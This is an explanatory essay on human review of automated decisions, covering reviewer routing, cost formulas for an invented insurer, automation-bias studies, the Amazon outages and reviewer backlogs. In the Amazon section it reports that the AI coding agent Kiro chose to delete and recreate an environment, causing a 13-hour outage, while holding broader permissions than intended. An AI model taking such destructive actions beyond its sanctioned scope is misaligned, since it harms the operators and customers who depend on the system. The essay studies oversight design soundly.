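Most of these laws call for a competent reviewer with the authority to change the decision, but they leave the organisation to find one. In practice, software picks the reviewer by following a routing rule that somebody wrote in advance.

The simplest rule sends each case to the next free person. This keeps waiting times short, but the kitchen claim might go to a handler who mostly deals with cars and doesn't know that household policies exclude slow leaks. The insurer therefore routes it to a specialist, which works as long as the system labels the claim correctly and enough specialists are at work. The insurer could also send every claim above $5,000 to a senior handler, or choose someone independent of the team that owns the system. If that team's bonuses depend on how many claims the system settles, its members have a reason to confirm the system's decisions.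 An outsider doesn't have that incentive but may take longer to understand the file.

Senior reviewers cost more. Suppose an ordinary reviewer is right 95% of the time and costs $20 a review, while a senior reviewer is right 98% of the time and costs $50. If an error costs $200, the senior reviewer's greater accuracy saves an average of $6 a review, much less than the extra $30. The senior reviewer is worth the money only when an error costs more than $30/0.03, or $1,000.

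That calculation assumes that the senior handler is more accurate. A manager who sends a case upwards usually expects the senior person to know the case, to be good at spotting the system's errors, to have the authority to overturn the system's decision, and to be free from pressure to approve it. Only the authority reliably comes with rank. A claims director can overturn any decision, but the handler who phoned the plumber knows more about the leak. Either might miss a date that the system had misread, because knowing about leaks is different from knowing how the system goes wrong. The director may also be under pressure to approve the system's decisions, having promised the board that it would save money.

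### Experience and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects reviewers from a system's errors. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories that help doctors decide what to do next. They believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each scan, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

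| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the system's suggestion was wrong, they were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced group, but they still misclassified more than half of those scans. At the rates in the table, the very experienced group would get about 71% of the 40 scans right and the inexperienced group about 62%, compared with 70% for someone who always copied the system.

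These figures probably don't carry over to a working hospital. Only five people were very experienced, and the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the study measured responses to a simulated system. That system was also wrong on 30% of the test scans.

Studies from 2025 also found that experience helps readers resist AI errors, though they differ on how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones, although each group made only 30 such readings. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong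 AI feedback reduced radiography students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%.

But experts may also resist good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports on doctors who assessed cases of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. When the AI's advice was correct, experts were more likely than non-experts to switch from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, and non-experts were more likely to use the advice to fix a mistake. An insurer that sends every referral to its most senior handlers might therefore catch more of the system's errors but also overturn more of its correct decisions.

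### Differences between individual reviewers

Years of service can also be a poor guide to who reviews best. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared 62 judges in a large US city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of 37,855 cases.

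The researchers couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But cases went to whichever judge was on shift, so the judges saw similar mixes of defendants. This let the researchers estimate the missing outcomes from the cases of judges who released more people. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they compared misconduct among those people with the estimated misconduct among the 80% whom the algorithm rated least risky.

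Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. The other 10% beat the algorithm. These judges had about as many years of experience as the rest, so a court would not have found them by sending disputed cases to its longest-serving judges. The only notable difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

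The better judges also overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so a manager couldn't have identified them from their override rates. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

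An insurer could look for its best reviewers by sending some referred claims to handlers at random and carefully checking their overrides. If one handler is right in 80 of 100 overrides and another in 60 of 100, the gap is unlikely to be chance. This comparison doesn't work if the insurer always sends the hardest claims to senior handlers, who may then look worse only because their claims are harder.

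Judges also respond to pressure. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the fact that bail judges received recommendations in only some cases, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. One explanation Albright offers is that a mistaken decision harms a judge less when the algorithm recommended it. A senior reviewer with a reputation to protect may have the same reason to agree with the system.

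### Assigning cases by expected cost

A company that has records on each reviewer can use them to decide who gets which case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, extend learning to defer from one reviewer to a team. One model estimates the chance that the AI system is right about a case, and another estimates the chance that each reviewer is right. For every possible assignment, the software multiplies the chance of an error by its cost. It then chooses the assignments with the lowest total expected cost, without giving anyone more cases than they can handle.

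Suppose the insurer has two claims to assign, and a senior and a junior handler each have time for one.

| Claim | Cost of an error | Senior's chance of error | Junior's chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | $600 | 10% | 15% |
| Water damage | $200 | 5% | 40% |

The insurer would do better to give the fraud claim to the junior handler and the water claim to the senior, for an expected cost of $90 + $10, or $100. The reverse is the more obvious choice, but its expected cost is $60 + $80, or $140. The senior is better at both, but her advantage is worth $70 on the water claim and only $30 on the fraud claim.

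The method needs only one reviewer's answer for each past case, so a company doesn't have to pay the whole team to review the same cases. Managers can change each person's limit from day to day without retraining the models. Alves and colleagues also train the AI on all kinds of cases, including those that people normally handle, so that it can take over when too few reviewers are available.

In simulated fraud detection with teams of nine analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives. However, the analysts were synthetic, and a real company would have fewer records for new staff.

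### The Amazon outages

Amazon's experience in March 2026 led to a public argument about whether senior engineers should approve AI-assisted work. It followed an incident involving Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon's engineers use.

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, let the AI coding agent Kiro make changes to a system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption, according to anonymous sources in a Financial Times report that GeekWire summarised. Amazon blamed user error, saying that the cause was a misconfigured role, or set of permissions, which could have caused the same problem with any tool. It said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, Kiro normally needs two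 people to sign off its changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, though The Stack noted that the company didn't specify who counted as a peer.

In early March, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week. NDTV, relaying Business Insider's account of internal documents, gives figures for two of them. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. Amazon's AI coding tool Q contributed to the incident, which caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone released a change without the formal documentation and approval process. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this outage lasted six hours and that shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their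 accounts.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's technology, discussed the failures at a weekly meeting on 10 March. According to the Financial Times, a document for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted the reference beforehand. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and others repeated this as fact.

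In its public reply, Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. In the public reply, Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

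The internal documents do describe other new approvals. Treadwell announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. NDTV reports a 90-day programme, covering about 335 critical systems, that requires two people to review an engineer's work before a change. This is compatible with Amazon's denial if the requirement depends on the system being changed, not the engineer's rank or use of AI. Outsiders still can't tell whether AI tools have made outages more common. Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence of this, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that the company has published no data.

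### Senior approval and staged release

The best argument for senior sign-off is that experienced engineers know things about a system that an AI tool doesn't. One of them might have known the wiki was out of date. Brent Ellis, an analyst quoted in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, argues that people act with an understanding of the overall environment, while an AI uses whatever resources it can reach to achieve its goal.

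But senior engineers can only stop changes that reach them. The change on 5 March skipped the approval process, and Kiro's permissions apparently let it act without the usual two approvals. More senior approvers would have made no difference in either case.

Sign-off also takes a lot of time. If ten junior engineers each produce six AI-assisted changes a day, and each change takes 20 minutes to read, the reviews take 20 hours, the full working day of two and a half senior engineers. If AI doubles the juniors' output, the company needs five senior engineers to review it. Hembree (2026) reports in *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* that Amazon's top security engineer has argued that human approval breaks down because "humans are not terribly consistent".

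Software can run automated checks on every change and block any that fail. A company can add staged release, in which a small share of customers get the new code first and the software withdraws it if errors rise. Suppose a fault would stop a million orders an hour if all customers had the faulty code. The company would lose six million orders in six hours, but only 5,000 if 1% of customers had the code for half an hour.

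However, automated checks find only the kinds of problem that somebody thought to test for, and they may pass a wrong delivery time that looks normal. Staged release doesn't help much if the change deletes something the company can't restore. It seems sensible to use automated checks and staged release for most changes, and to save senior engineers' time for those that are hard to reverse. Treadwell's plan was similar in one respect, because the extra friction was temporary while Amazon invested in "deterministic and agentic safeguards" (fixed rules and AI tools) as a more durable solution.

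### The moral crumple zone

A senior engineer who signs off a change may also get the blame if it fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room didn't directly display the water level in a key tank, and the operators, misled by other readings, shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the operators hadn't designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish also discusses the self-driving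 Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver then faced possible manslaughter charges.

The insurer's manager who signs 400 decisions a day is in a similar position, because other people chose the software, the threshold and her workload. Giving the job to a director wouldn't solve this unless the director had more time or could refuse to sign.

The Kiro incident only partly fits Elish's idea. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* compared Amazon's response to firing the lifeguards and then blaming the swimmers for drowning. But people did control Kiro's permissions, and in its March statement about the shopping site, Amazon accepted that its systems had let an engineering team's mistake have a broader impact than it should have.

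Reviewers still need some responsibility for their decisions. Dratsch told RSNA that making people feel accountable can reduce automation bias, though the study of judges before elections suggests public scrutiny can also make them follow a system more closely without improving the results. An organisation could hold reviewers responsible for what they control, such as reading the plumber's report and giving a reason for their decision. The system's owner would then answer for any error that a careful reviewer couldn't have found in the time available.

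## Whether reviewers correct the system's errors

A reviewer who changes a system's decision may correct an error or introduce one, and the review takes time either way. Reviews help only if the benefit of correcting errors outweighs the harm from introducing them and the time the reviews take.

As before, let p be the probability that the system is right, c_r the cost of a review and c_e the cost of an error. Suppose a reviewer corrects a share s of the system's errors and spoils a share f of its correct decisions. If a spoiled decision costs as much as any other error, a review is worthwhile when

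c_e × [(1 − p)s − pf] > c_r.

The table applies this to the invented insurer, where each review costs $20 and each error costs $200. Reviewers are assumed to correct 70% of errors and wrongly change 5% of correct decisions.

| Claims | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Effect on the cost of errors | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 hardest | 112 | 17 | $19,000 less | $10,000 |
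| The 1,500 harder | 126 | 66 | $12,000 less | $30,000 |
| The 8,000 easy | 112 | 392 | $56,000 more | $160,000 |

The reviewers are equally careful with all three groups, but only reviewing the hardest claims pays for itself. On the 1,500 harder claims, about two thirds of the reviewers' overrides are right, but the reviews still lose $18,000. On the easy claims, the reviews do harm even if the reviewers' time is free, because the system makes so few errors that most overrides are mistakes.

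### What the override rate leaves out

Few organisations know s or f, but most can easily count overrides. Suppose three offices each review 1,000 decisions and override 20 of them, a rate of 2%.

| Office | Errors by the system | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak system, inattentive reviewers | 150 | 20 | 0 | 130 |
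| Accurate system, poor reviewers | 20 | 5 | 15 | 30 |

A manager who sees only the 2% can't tell these offices apart. The same problem arises with VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that estimates the risk of domestic violence. An external audit in 2022 found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. In its TechDispatch, the EDPS accepts that such a figure may reflect trust in the tool but doubts that the officers were judging for themselves, and the figure is consistent with both explanations.

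To find out whether reviewers correct the system's errors, someone has to independently check a sample of reviewed cases, including cases where the reviewer agreed with the system. This is similar to the insurer's random sampling of unreferred claims.

### Average results across experiments

Researchers can measure reviewers' effect more directly by comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools more than 100 such experiments. It puts their results on a common scale using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

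On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI outperformed them.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers that barely overlap with the first set. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). If performance follows a normal distribution, an average result by people with AI would beat about 70% of results by people alone, but only about 36% of results by the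 better of people alone and AI alone.

A company that gives its staff an AI system can expect their work to improve, but their decisions may still be worse than those the system would make alone. Companies that only compare how staff perform with and without the system won't notice this.

These averages are a rough guide to how reviewers perform in an escalation path. Many of the experiments tested people who used AI to help with a task, rather than people who checked its finished decisions. The results also varied enormously between experiments. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The better of two parties is also a demanding standard, since an organisation may not know in advance which one it is.

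The 2024 result supports referring only some cases, because a competent handler is more likely to outperform the system on the insurer's hardest claims than on its easy ones.

The 2026 analysis also found better results in experiments where people and AI divided the work. This is a correlation, and those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. But an insurer could try it cheaply by asking the reviewer to judge when the leak began and letting the system calculate the payment.

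### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory system

Lawmakers often expect reviewers to catch discrimination as well as ordinary mistakes. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this expectation with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

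The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, to represent doing a job, and played a game in which they could return borrowed money, to represent repaying a loan. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system to predict who would do well. The "fair" kind ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" kind used them, and favoured men strongly and Germans more weakly.

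Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, some saw grades from a fair system, and some saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so a participant could see when an applicant gained points for being a man.

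The professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system, and with the generic system they discriminated against women instead. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias based on nationality.

However, participants didn't follow either system closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a system's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants rejected much of the advice, but the system's bias still changed whom they picked, so a high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are correcting the errors that matter.

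Pay may have influenced participants' decisions. The researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and most would have earned more by always following the system, whether it was fair or generic. An employer that rewards recruiters for results and also expects them to resist a discriminatory system may be making incompatible demands. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer, and they showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines.

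But the stakes in the experiment were small, and nobody had to defend a choice to a rejected applicant or a court. Real recruiters may behave differently. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes how recruiters at the job site Jobindex decide for each job whether to look at the AI's recommendations, often based on the job's industry and apparent difficulty. Those who look at them can then search for more candidates themselves.

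### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The most encouraging evidence on reviewers comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used government records to score each report from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

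The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong data, often zeros, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done up to the end of 2017.

Staff did not follow the tool blindly, as they treated reports with the same displayed score differently. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose displayed score was too low, but around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in the first group and 15% of those in the second, so the staff seem to have picked out real risks.

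Staff were less successful at correcting the score when it was too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have had the label. Below the highest scores, an overestimate made little difference to what they did. Staff who worry about missing an abused child may find it easier to add an investigation than to drop one, and they also needed a supervisor's approval to drop one labelled mandatory.

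Staff did take the tool into account. After its introduction, they investigated more of the highest-risk families and fewer of those at low or moderate risk, while the total number of investigations stayed about the same.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff succeeded because they heard the call, could look up the correct records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. New recruits who have always had a score might do worse. The study was a retrospective look at an accident, with no control group, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. It can't show which of the staff's advantages made the difference.

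### The Colorado trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and followed 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For about half of households, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years.

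Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, so they must have made better choices about which ones to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when they had the score, compared with 6% when they didn't.

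Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. The tool used family history and had no information about the current allegation. Grimon and Mills found that the teams' notes mentioned custody, siblings and changes over time more often when a score was available. This may be because the score saved the teams from piecing together the family's history and left them more time for the current allegation. Almost all the benefit came from complicated reports, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

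This trial shows that a tool can improve people's decisions. An organisation that is deciding whether to keep its reviewers needs a different comparison, between the system alone and the system with people, and the law did not allow the researchers to let the tool decide alone. They estimated the result in three steps:

1. They ranked the children by score and assumed that the tool would investigate the top 30%.
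2. For children whom people had investigated but the tool would not, they assumed that leaving out the investigation would have done no harm. This favours the tool.
3. For children whom the tool would have investigated but people had not, they tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation.

Under realistic assumptions, staff using the tool did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that the combination would outperform automation, but their estimates for children's health support only the weaker claim that staff probably did no worse than the tool under assumptions favorable to the tool. The case for keeping staff is stronger on fairness, because using the tool alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families without an apparent gain in safety.

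The trial also offers some evidence on mandatory rules like Allegheny's. Among children with the top score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean when the teams had no access to the tool, but only 0.1 above when they did. Forcing teams with the tool to investigate every child with a score of 20 would have added little, because they were already finding most of the children in danger.

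### Merchants' overrides at a car-parts retailer

Overrides can also lose money on average and still be worth allowing in some cases. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-based decision tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

Although the average doesn't show it, merchants did better than the tool on products with growing sales and worse on mature and declining ones. A newer product gives the tool less sales history to learn from, so a merchant who knows the market may add something. The merchant's hunch is probably worth less for an older product, because the tool has plenty of data.

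A retailer that looked only at the average effect of overrides might ban them and lose the gains on growing products. It would do better to let merchants override freely on those products and ask for specific evidence on the rest. An insurer can't use one retailer's results to decide which overrides to restrict, but it could similarly compare overrides on new kinds of policy with those on old ones.

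### Why the results differ

These studies differ most clearly in what the reviewers knew. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers deliberately limited the AI to characteristics that participants could also see. Participants had no extra facts to help them improve on its predictions, only their own opinions. In Allegheny and Colorado, staff knew what the caller had just reported, information that neither tool had.

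The EDPS's TechDispatch recounts the underlying problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check the machine's work. A reviewer with the same data as the machine and less skill has little chance of succeeding. But a reviewer who has information the system can't read, such as a plumber's report, may not need to be better at the rest of the task.

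Grimon and Mills suggest that restricting a tool's data may help people work with it, because they know what is left for them to judge. This may be sensible where the law requires a person to decide anyway. Where it doesn't, an insurer that kept plumbers' reports from its system only to leave reviewers something to judge could make more errors and spend more on reviews.

Whether reviewers correct the system's errors may also depend on whether they see its output before or after considering the case themselves. The Colorado teams heard the whole allegation before anyone looked up the score, and radiologists in the German breast-screening study read each scan before any alert appeared. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the system's grades appeared alongside the applicants' details, so participants had no chance to form a view first. But none of these studies randomly assigned the order,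 so they can't separate the effect of timing from that of other differences between them.

Reviewers also differ in how much they learn about the results of their decisions. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. Child protection staff learn what an investigator found, but may hear nothing more about a family they decided not to visit. Even when results come quickly, they may not show whether the reviewer was right to override the tool. A merchant who does so can see how the product sells, but not how it would have sold if the tool had decided.

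### Explanations, guidance and training

Many organisations try to improve reviews by having the system explain its decisions, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, though this is another correlation. Explanations can also make a bad recommendation more convincing. The TechDispatch describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. They chose less accurately when the AI's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, limited explanation. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants could see exactly how gender affected the grades and still followed the generic system as much as the fair one.

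Clear rules about when to override may be more useful. The professionals in that experiment asked for them, and the Joint Research Centre's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) recommends them but did not test them. The Colorado county gave its staff examples of when to override the score before the trial. State law requires an investigation for a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, whatever the score. A child with a long history and a high score does not need one if the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. The trial can't show how much these examples helped, because all the staff had the same training.

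Training can also include cases that the system gets wrong. The EDPS cites 2008 research on industrial process control, which found less automation bias among people who had experienced failures during training. Most remedies have weaker evidence behind them, but the people in this research monitored machinery, and a claims handler may need to see failures that look like real claims.

### An independent first judgement

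The EDPS suggests that reviewers could record their own decision before they see the system's, if the case isn't urgent. A reviewer who has to decide first can't simply confirm the system's decision. The EDPS says this can reduce automation bias but doesn't estimate by how much, so an organisation that adopts this practice should measure the effect.

Suppose a claims handler decides 200 claims before seeing the system's answers, and her decisions differ from the system's on 40. After seeing the answers, she drops 30 of her objections. A second handler then finds that she had been right about 24 of those 30. Seeing the system's answers lost the insurer 24 corrections and prevented six mistakes, so the insurer should stop letting her change her decisions without new evidence. If she had been right about only six of the 30, the insurer should want her to give the system's answers more weight.

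This method takes longer because the handler has to assess every claim from the beginning. An insurer could limit it to the hardest claims, or use it on a random tenth of referrals to measure how much the system's answer influences each reviewer.

When two people review a case, the second may likewise defer to the first if he sees the first one's decision. If they decide separately, their agreement is stronger evidence that the decision is right, though both may still make the same mistake.

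### Written reasons

Many organisations ask reviewers to explain an override but not a confirmation. The EDPS also mentions explanations only for rejected outputs. This gives a busy reviewer a reason to agree with the system, because they can confirm its output with one click instead of writing an explanation. Asking for a reason in both cases would remove this difference in effort.

None of these studies provides direct evidence for the recommendation that reviewers give written reasons when they agree with the system. There is some indirect evidence, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note that earlier research found less automation bias among people who had to account for their decisions. The Allegheny figures also suggest that an extra step doesn't always stop people from disagreeing, since staff declined to investigate about a third of the reports labelled mandatory, even though each refusal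 needed a supervisor's approval. They might have declined more without that rule.

Reviewers' reasons are useful only if they contain information, and a reviewer can paste "I agree with the assessment" into a thousand files. The insurer could instead ask reviewers for one fact from the file that supports the decision and one that counts against it. For the kitchen claim, the handler would then have to look for evidence of when the leak began, and would probably find the plumber's report.

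### Feedback on past decisions

The Joint Research Centre also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. It didn't test this either, but the merchants' results suggest what such data could show. Suppose a handler learns that she was right in 45 of her last 50 overrides on water damage but in only 20 of her last 50 on car repairs. She can keep overriding the system on water claims and override it on car claims only when she has a fact that it lacks.

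The feedback must also cover decisions the handler confirmed, because a handler judged only on wrong overrides can get a perfect record by never overriding anything. Since complaints won't reveal overpayments, the insurer needs to check a random sample of each handler's cases, which makes feedback slow and fairly expensive.

### Planted errors

Airports test baggage screeners with Threat Image Projection, software that adds pictures of fictional weapons or bombs to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times. Screeners have to respond as if the threat were real, and then learn at once whether they caught it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends the same approach for people who oversee automated decisions, because attention tends to fade when a system rarely fails. It gives no figures for how much the method improves detection.

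Planted errors give the insurer an estimate of s, the share of errors that reviewers correct, even if they don't make anyone more attentive. Suppose the insurer adds 50 claims with known wrong decisions to the queue over a month, and reviewers correct 35. The estimate of s is then 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. Reviewing the 50 claims costs $1,000. The insurer should also plant some difficult but correct decisions to estimate f, the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly override. Otherwise, reviewers who became suspicious and overrode everything would score 100%.

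A fake claim is harder to make than a fake X-ray image because the invoice, the photographs and the customer's account all have to be consistent. If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, the estimate of how often reviewers catch errors will be too high. Old claims on which the system made a real mistake are probably the best test cases, as long as the reviewers don't remember them and the software removes them before anyone is paid twice.

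## Reviewer workload, waiting times and unanswered referrals

The insurer's 90% threshold sends 2,000 claims a day to reviewers, and the calculations so far have assumed that a reviewer is always free. If each review takes eight minutes, the 2,000 reviews take about 267 hours, so the insurer needs 34 reviewers working eight full hours. If meetings, training and breaks take up two of those hours, it needs 45. At 12 minutes a review, the time assumed earlier for a manager to read a file properly, it needs 50 even if they spend all eight hours reviewing.

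With 20 reviewers, the insurer can review 1,200 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 800 a day. After ten working days, 8,000 claims are waiting. If reviewers take claims in the order they arrive, one referred that evening waits nearly seven working days.

Even 34 reviewers can handle only 40 more claims a day than normally arrive. If a storm brings 3,000 referrals in one day, they finish 2,040 that day and need another 24 working days to clear the remaining 960. With 40 reviewers, the insurer would clear the backlog in two days.

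### Ways to reduce a backlog

The table compares several responses. It assumes that eight minutes of a reviewer's time costs $20, that the system's decision takes effect on any claim nobody reviews, and that reviewers make mistakes only in the last row, where they have less time. It leaves out the cost of waiting.

| Response | Reviews a day | Errors left | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employ 34 reviewers | 2,000 | 160 | $72,000 |
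| Keep 20 reviewers, who take the claims with the highest expected loss | 1,200 | 256 | $75,200 |
| Lower the threshold so that only the 500 hardest claims go to a person | 500 | 340 | $78,000 |
| Keep 20 reviewers, who take claims in order of arrival | 1,200 | 296 | $83,200 |
| Keep 20 reviewers, who spend 4.8 minutes on each claim and get 90% right | 2,000 | 360 | $96,000 |

Ranking claims by expected loss costs only $3,200 a day more than having a full staff, because the 800 claims left unreviewed come from a group the system gets right 88% of the time. One more reviewer would check 60 of these claims a day and catch about seven errors, saving $1,440 at a cost of $1,200 in pay and other expenses. If reviewers were right only 95% of the time, the extra reviewer would save $840 a day, which is too little to justify the hire.

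Ranking claims by expected loss has much the same effect as lowering the confidence threshold when every error costs the same, but the effects can differ greatly when claim amounts vary. A $50,000 claim at 97% confidence has an expected loss of $1,500, while a $300 claim at 70% has an expected loss of $90. If the insurer holds low-ranked claims instead of releasing them, some may never be reviewed because more urgent ones keep arriving, so it should also set a maximum wait.

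The insurer could limit the system to 6,000 claims a day so that its 20 reviewers can keep up with referrals. But 4,000 customers a day would then have to wait for the system instead, including 3,200 with easy claims that need no reviewer. Slowing down makes more sense where a company controls how much work arrives, as it does with AI agents that write code. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that large software organisations were short of review capacity even before agents began producing changes. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list ways that systems of several agents can fail, including oversight becoming overloaded before people can intervene.

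Shorter reviews eliminate the queue without new hires. In this example, though, reviewers must still get more than about 95% of claims right in 4.8 minutes each for shorter reviews to do better than ranking. At 90%, the insurer saves only $4,000 a day compared with having no reviewers.

### A threshold that depends on the queue

Saketos and colleagues adapt the ordinary threshold formula to a growing queue. To the cost of a review, c_r, they add the cost of the extra waiting that one more referral causes, here called d:

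threshold = 1 − (c_r + d)/c_e.

If the queue is empty and reviewers are fast, d is zero and the formula is the same as before. As the queue grows, d rises and the threshold falls, so the system refers fewer cases.

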